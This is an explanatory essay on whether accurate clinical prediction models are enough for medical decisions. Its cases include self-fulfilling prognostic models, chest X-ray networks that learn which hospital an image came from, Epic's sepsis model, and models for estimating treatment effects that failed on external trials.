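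### When a randomised trial is needed

Randomised trials assign treatments at random, which makes the treatment groups exchangeable. A trial is needed when doctors choose treatments for reasons that are missing from the records, or when hardly anyone has received the treatment. However, *From algorithms to action* adds that a single trial usually has too few patients to show how a treatment's effect depends on many patient characteristics at once.

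One way around this is to combine the average effect from a trial with a model's estimate of each person's risk without treatment. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, it prevents the outcome in 5 of every 100 people whose risk is 20%, but in only 1 of every 100 whose risk is 4%. A risk model can then identify who has most to gain, provided the drug cuts everyone's risk by about the same proportion.

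*Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart disease in New Zealand, compared several ways of doing this with a simpler method, in which researchers change an input to an ordinary risk model and see how far the predicted risk falls. The simpler method often gave similar results. This is somewhat reassuring for heart disease, where many of the usual inputs, such as smoking and blood pressure, are known causes. But the finding would be a poor guide to the kidney model discussed earlier, whose main input was creatinine.

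The ideal trial is sometimes impossible to run. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to decide at random which pneumonia patients to send home, because some severely ill patients would miss care that their doctors would have given them. They proposed instead to give a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. This would show whether using the model helps patients, but not how hospital care affects each kind of patient.

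### Self-fulfilling predictions

After hospitals start using a model, they often check it by measuring its accuracy again. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass this check even when using it harms patients.

One example is radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to it, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the people it would have helped.

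In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy, compared with 20% without it. When every patient gets radiotherapy, the model has an AUROC of 0.60. If the hospital follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival falls from 40% to 20%, and the AUROC rises to 0.71.

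The model had already ranked the patients with fast-growing tumours as more likely to die. When more of them died, the two groups became easier to tell apart, so the AUROC rose.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens in a whole class of cases. If doctors treat only the patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment harms nobody, the AUROC can never fall after the model comes into use. Their proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. In that setting, the meaning of a change in the AUROC depends on who got the treatment before and after:

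| Treated before | Treated afterwards | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | Only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The pneumonia plan belongs in the third row because all the patients in the records were in hospital, whereas the plan would have kept only high-risk patients there. At the invented hospital, the AUROC would drop from 0.57 to 0.40 as patients with asthma began to die at home. The asthma model would therefore not be a self-fulfilling prophecy, and monitoring could reveal the problem, but only after those patients had died.

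A model's accuracy can also fall because doctors used its predictions to help patients. Suppose a model correctly identifies people with a 20% risk of a heart attack among others with a 5% risk, and doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that lowers their risk to 5%. The model's AUROC will fall to 0.5, no better than guessing. A hospital that looked only at AUROC might abandon a model that was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

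Calibration is more informative than the AUROC here. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay well calibrated after doctors start using it only if their decisions stay the same or change only where the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions, which is too strong, because dropping a treatment that makes no difference to the outcome can spare patients its side effects and save money. The Pittsburgh researchers hoped for this when they looked for patients who would do equally well at home.

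Retraining can hide the damage. If the cancer hospital updated its model with the new records, it would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and would be well calibrated again. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, including many people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would have no new cases to learn this from.

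*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that the problem remains even when a prediction doesn't change the outcome. If doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts her death, she dies whether or not treatment would have saved her. The records look the same in both cases, so the doctors can't tell whether the prediction was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. But those doctors may have noticed something encouraging about their patients, who could then do better than others with the same score.

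Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns which doctors can use the model, much like the one Cooper and colleagues recommended in 1997. Comparing deaths before and after a hospital adopts the model is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also object that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI deals mainly with predictive performance.

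### Estimating treatment effects with machine learning

Researchers can also train models to estimate a treatment's effect on each kind of patient, so doctors don't have to infer it from risk. Few such models are ready for use. According to *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, an October 2026 review, most models in that field still estimate how patients will do under the care they already get, and doctors should not treat them as validated tools for choosing a therapy.

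The simplest method, called a T-learner, trains one model on treated patients and another on untreated ones. For a new patient, it subtracts one prediction from the other. If the models predict a 48% risk of death or disability with aspirin and 50% without it, the estimated effect is a reduction of 2 percentage points. An S-learner trains a single model that includes the treatment as an input, then compares its predictions with and without the treatment. A causal forest builds many decision trees, but it splits patients into groups that differ in treatment effect rather than in outcome, as an ordinary forest would.

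Estimates of how much a patient will benefit from a treatment are hard to check because no patient both gets the treatment and goes without it. But researchers can sort the patients in a randomised trial by their estimated benefit and see whether the treatment worked better among those with high estimates.

Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on data from two large trials of aspirin given soon after a stroke, the International Stroke Trial (19,435 patients) and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (21,106 patients). They trained each method on two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with many random splits. They also trained the methods on one trial and tested them on the other.

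The methods seemed to work in the training data, where patients predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse with it than without it, and those predicted to benefit did better with it. This pattern disappeared in the test data, and none of the 17 methods passed, even when the test patients came from the same trial as the training patients. More complex methods such as random forests separated the groups more sharply in training but did no better in testing. The spread of estimated benefits usually looked similar in the training and test data, and some earlier studies had accepted this similarity as enough evidence that a method worked.

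This is strong evidence against using these estimates to decide who should get aspirin after a stroke. It is weaker evidence against the methods themselves, because aspirin may help nearly all stroke patients about equally, leaving little difference for any method to find. The test could also miss modest differences. A third of the International Stroke Trial is about 6,000 patients. If half of them die or become dependent on others, and researchers split all 6,000 into high-benefit and low-benefit halves, chance alone will often make aspirin's effect differ by up to 5 percentage points between the halves. Predicting who will benefit requires far more patients than predicting who will do badly.

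### FINGERS-7B and the prevention of dementia

A team centred at MIT developed FINGERS-7B, a foundation model for preventing Alzheimer's disease. The Picower Institute, a neuroscience institute at MIT, announced that the model predicts a person's risk, the likely course of their cognitive decline, and "the effect of candidate interventions, from dietary change to therapeutics". If this is true, the model can predict how an intervention would change a person's outcome, which the pneumonia models could not.

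Gollwitzer, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026) describe it more cautiously in *FINGERS-7B*, writing of "causally-motivated modeling" and of moving "toward predicting intervention effects". They trained the model on DNA from gut bacteria and on 300,000 profiles of the small molecules involved in metabolism, then adapted it with clinical data from WW-FINGERS, an international network of trials testing whether healthier habits can prevent dementia.

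The model detects Alzheimer's before symptoms appear with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.68–0.76 for established methods that use gut bacteria. It also predicts cognitive decline three to five years before symptoms, with an AUROC of 0.89. These results are good for prediction but are not evidence about interventions. A change in gut bacteria could predict dementia because it contributes to the disease, or because people in the early stages eat differently.

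The main evidence about interventions is that people whom the model classed as likely to benefit improved 2.3 times as much as others under a programme of lifestyle changes. Whether this supports the claim depends on how much similar people outside the programme improved. Suppose that the high-benefit group improved by 2.3 points on a memory test and the rest by 1 point. If the same two groups among controls improved by 2 points and 0.7 points, the programme added 0.3 points for both, and the model only identified people who would have improved more anyway. They might have had a bad day at the first test or learned more from taking it. If both control groups improved by 0.7 points, the programme added 1.6 points for the high-benefit group and 0.3 for the rest, and the model's classification would reflect a real difference in benefit.

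Gollwitzer and colleagues also report four routes from the gut to the brain, each accounting for 23–41% of an effect. Randomising the programme does not make such figures causal, because the changes in people's gut bacteria are not themselves randomised. People who follow the diet most closely may also exercise more, and the exercise could improve both their bacteria and their memory.

There is good evidence that such programmes help on average. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) reported that the programme tested in LatAm-FINGERS, a trial across Latin America, improved memory and thinking in older adults at risk of decline. In an earlier US trial, POINTER, a structured programme with coaching worked better than a self-guided one. But an average benefit does not show who benefits most, and a model that estimated the same benefit for everyone would be consistent with both results.

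Gollwitzer and colleagues tested their model on three trials with 4,950 participants in total, about a quarter as many as in either of the stroke trials, where all 17 methods failed. The comparison isn't exact, because a memory score carries more information per person than whether someone died or became dependent, and the effect of a lifestyle programme may vary more than that of aspirin. Still, a real difference in benefit should also appear in people whose data weren't used to build the model.

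The most direct test would use a randomised trial whose data were not used to train the model. The team would publish the model's estimate of each participant's benefit before seeing any results. Other researchers would then calculate the difference in outcomes between the programme and control groups, separately for people with high and low estimates. They should also check whether the model does better than a simple method, such as sorting people by age or first memory score. If the model passed, a second trial could compare outcomes for people whose doctors did and did not use it to choose a programme.

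The claim about dietary change needs separate evidence. A trial that changes diet, exercise and mental activity together can't show what diet does alone, so researchers would have to randomise diet by itself. To test whether gut bacteria contribute to any effect of diet, they would also have to change the bacteria directly, without changing people's habits, and see whether memory declines more slowly. A claim about a drug would need a trial of that drug.

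## Whether accurate prediction is enough for medicine

A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how, and doctors will prescribe it anyway. Some philosophers think doctors should treat predictive models the same way. If a model has proved accurate at a task, doctors could use it for that task without an explanation of the disease or of the model.

### London's argument

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine seldom meets the standard of explanation that critics set for machine learning. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know enough about its loads and materials to calculate it. Doctors rarely know that much about a disease. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and still aren't certain why it works. A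 doctor's judgement can also be hard to explain, for instance when she decides whether a trial's result applies to a patient much older than those in the trial.

London also argued that the theories doctors do have are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that this was false. In his view, testing whether a treatment works is more reliable than reasoning from a plausible account of why it should. Preferring a simpler but less accurate model therefore puts patients at risk of missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests, unless the simpler model has another benefit that makes up for that risk.

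In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues think scurvy illustrates London's point well, because citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors before anybody knew why it worked. But the remedy failed after the navy switched to limes, which supports the opposing view.

London wanted regulators to restrict even accurate models to tasks on which researchers had tested them with data from varied places. He also wanted trials to compare each model with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients. Such trials would help settle a common objection, that doctors may make better use of a slightly less accurate model if they can understand how it reaches its predictions.

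### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a plausible theory that harmed patients. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the beats. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, the trial included only patients in whom the drugs could do this. It then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. After an average of ten months, the deaths were:

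| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The investigators stopped giving both drugs because of the extra deaths. When they published these figures in 1991, they still did not know how the drugs had caused the deaths, but doctors could stop prescribing the drugs without knowing this.

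Pierce and colleagues give a similar example. Dopamine makes patients produce more urine, so doctors used it to prevent acute kidney injury. They stopped after randomised trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

CAST is good evidence for running trials but weaker evidence for relying on accurate predictions. The extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, just as scrubbing yellow fingers would not prevent lung cancer. The harm became clear only in a randomised trial of the drugs, so a high AUROC cannot replace the kind of evidence that justifies prescribing lithium.

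### Reliability as a reason for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend trust in opaque models with a view called computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors may believe a model's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program calculates doses of chemotherapy, for example, four kinds of evidence would support its reliability:

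- **Verification and validation:** its answers match known solutions and experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** its results do not depend on an accident of how its developers built it.
- **Track record:** similar programs have succeeded or failed in the past.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists have judged the program and its results.

Durán and Jongsma don't think transparency can replace this evidence. If a second program shows which features of a mole led the first to diagnose skin cancer, the doctor has to trust the second program's account, which she may be no better able to check than the first program's diagnosis. They still count transparency as one more sign of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that trust doesn't require it.

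They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both could accept the model's estimate and still disagree about how to weigh the risk of infection against the side effects.

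In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues object to the comparison with aspirin because aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a model that never changes depends on its surroundings more than aspirin does, because a hospital's scanners, staff and record-keeping all affect its inputs. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions, and give the example of Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments that was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A model's good track record at one hospital may therefore be weak evidence that it will work at another, unless someone knows what its accuracy depends on.

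### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well networks that read chest X-rays work at hospitals whose images they weren't trained on. The researchers used 158,323 images from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images, and one on both, then measured each network's AUROC on images not used to train it.

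| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

On a test set that pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images, the network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931, far higher than at either hospital alone. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so a model could rank most pairs correctly by identifying the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

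Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The clues it used included the markers that technicians place in the image to show left and right.

The researchers then tested whether networks would use this when detecting pneumonia. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only how common pneumonia was at each. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one as at the other, the network's score rose at those two hospitals but not in Indiana.

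The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data did no worse in Indiana than within NIH or Mount Sinai alone. People often cite its drop from 0.931 to 0.815 as a failure at a new hospital, but the drop appeared mainly because the pooled test had exaggerated how well the network could recognise pneumonia. The networks trained at only one of the two hospitals failed more clearly, since they did worse when tested at the other.

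Models for COVID-19 had a more extreme version of the problem. Early in the pandemic, some developers took all their images of infected patients from one collection and all the others from another. A network could then reach a near-perfect score by learning to tell the collections apart. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek, Su-In Lee and colleagues copied this design (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). Their networks did well on held-out images from the same collections, but accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals. Feature attribution showed that the networks relied partly on text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position.

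Networks trained on a second dataset did just as badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected fewer problems because all its images came from one region. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers examined hundreds of slightly different models, so the result was not peculiar to one training run. DeGrave thought that hospitals rarely or never used such models to treat patients, since they normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

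A model's performance can also decline at the institution where it was built. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which included patients from almost a year later.

### Epic's sepsis model

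Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them (about 12%) involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

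The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and counted each case as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and it even used antibiotics as an input. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

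An accuracy figure means little until people agree on what the model is predicting. Pierce and colleagues report that models for acute kidney injury have used 44 definitions of it. Two hospitals could both have accurate models for "kidney injury" that warn doctors about different kinds of patients because they define the injury differently.

Later tests of Epic's first model gave very uneven results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also from 2026.

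In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
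| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version beat the old one at every site; the old one's scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, so its warnings no longer just reflected what doctors had already done. But the right alert threshold differed widely between sites, and a hospital that copied Emory's threshold would not get Emory's results. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

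These figures may slightly overstate the model's performance. The definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help a patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives.

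Other sepsis models tend to score lower in use than in development. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review from August 2025, lists one, TREWS, with an AUROC of 0.97 in its developers' data and 0.88 in a prospective study at five hospitals. The review concludes that many such models still lack external validation and that their effect on patients is largely uncertain.

### Schizophrenia models in new trials

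Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others, so a model that predicted who would improve could be very useful. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues built such models in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), using data from five randomised trials with 1,513 patients. The models used 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and which treatment each patient received, to predict remission after four weeks.

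They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of patients who went into remission whom the model identified, and the share of the others whom it identified. Guessing gives 0.5. The average results were:

| How the researchers tested the models | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the same patients used for training | 0.72 |
| On held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
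| On patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| On one trial after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Models trained on one trial did better than chance on another in only 3 of 20 tests. The pattern was the same with a more flexible method, the random forest, and with other definitions of improvement.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons. The patients may have differed too much between trials, which included teenagers, older adults and people having their first episode. The trials may not have recorded important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on details of how each trial was run, whose effects a model cannot learn from one trial because the details were the same for everyone in it. The results cannot show which reason is right.

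The main models in this study were a form of linear regression, whose weights anyone can read. Epic's first model was also a regression, though Epic kept its details private. Making a model easy to read therefore doesn't protect against this kind of failure. A doctor could see that a blood test had a large weight and still not know whether the result would matter in another trial.

### Testing again or knowing why

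Someone who shares London's view could point out that testing exposed all these failures. Nobody needed a theory of sepsis to discover that Epic's first model did badly in Michigan. The second version is much better because of a clearer definition and local training rather than a new explanation of the disease. On this view, hospitals should test models more often and in more places.

This is a strong reply, but testing has limits. A hospital may have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. The Indiana dataset contained 3,807 X-rays but only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the AUROC of 0.815 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. The estimate would be even less certain for a rarer disease. A test also cannot rule out distribution shift the following month, and the hospital may discover dangerous errors only after they harm patients.

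Knowing what produced a correlation can reveal a problem earlier. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the COVID-19 models would fail because they knew where the images came from. Anyone who knew that Epic had used doctors' orders to date the onset of sepsis could have predicted that its model would do worse if it had to warn doctors before they gave those orders. Both predictions relied on knowledge of hospitals and data collection, and neither required knowing how the virus damages the lungs or how sepsis develops.

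Pierce and colleagues make a more general argument for causal knowledge. They agree with London that accuracy is usually enough for a doctor treating today's patient, provided the model is more accurate than her other options. But they hold that keeping a model accurate takes attention to causal mechanisms:

1. A model trained only on associations can be accurate while the circumstances stay the same.
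2. Circumstances change, for example when the model moves to a hospital with a different type of X-ray machine.
3. Data could reveal which associations are causal if they included every relevant factor in every relevant combination, under stable background conditions.
4. Clinical data never meet this standard for certain, and deciding which factors are relevant takes a theory of how the disease and the data arise.
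5. So doctors who want lasting accuracy must keep studying causes.

The first four steps are convincing, but the conclusion is too strong if it means that every model needs a known mechanism. A hospital could retrain its model each year and keep it fairly accurate without learning why any input matters. This would work best when changes are slow and the disease is common. It would not help in the first weeks of a new epidemic. Retraining can also hide harm that the model itself has caused, as the radiotherapy example showed.

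Relying on causal knowledge has its own risks, since the doctors who prescribed encainide and dopamine wrongly thought they understood what those drugs would do. Pierce and colleagues accept this, and say that a mechanism never justifies a treatment without a trial. Causal knowledge is useful for deciding which tests to run first. If a developer suspects that a network recognises the scanner, she can test it on patients who had X-rays on two machines, which is faster than waiting for it to fail at a new hospital.

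### What different uses require

**Triage** means deciding which patients need attention first. A triage model has to be accurate at the hospital that uses it and warn staff about patients they have not already noticed. Epic's second model typically gave its correct warnings between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site. Staff also need time to respond, and 21 to 35 alerts for each case is a heavy load. None of this requires an explanation of sepsis. But if a low score leads staff to withhold care, they need to know the patient's risk without that care, as the pneumonia patients with asthma showed.

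In **diagnosis**, the patient either has the disease already or does not, so researchers can often check a model against a better test. A doctor can use an accurate diagnosis without knowing what caused the disease, just as she can recognise measles from white spots inside the cheeks. She needs evidence that the model works at other hospitals and on other scanners, and it helps to know what the model relies on. DeGrave describes a network that infers COVID-19 partly from signs of old age in an X-ray. If older patients are more likely to be infected and a doctor has already allowed for this, she would count the patient's age twice by raising her estimate again because of the network's result.

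**Choosing a treatment** requires an estimate of its effect, which a randomised trial can give without explaining how the treatment works. To choose between treatments for individual patients, a model must also identify who benefits more, in patients outside the trial that produced it. The schizophrenia models could not reliably predict even who would improve, and the methods for personalising aspirin after a stroke failed within their own trials.

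Accurate prediction is least adequate for **research** into causes. Pierce and colleagues consider patients with sepsis who develop acute kidney injury, and imagine a drug that completely prevents the injury. If 40% of patients with kidney injury die, compared with 20% of those without it, the drug might halve deaths in the first group. But it might save nobody if the worst infections damage the kidneys and kill patients by a separate route. As with the blood marker, predictions could be accurate in either case, so researchers would still have to find out how sepsis kills.
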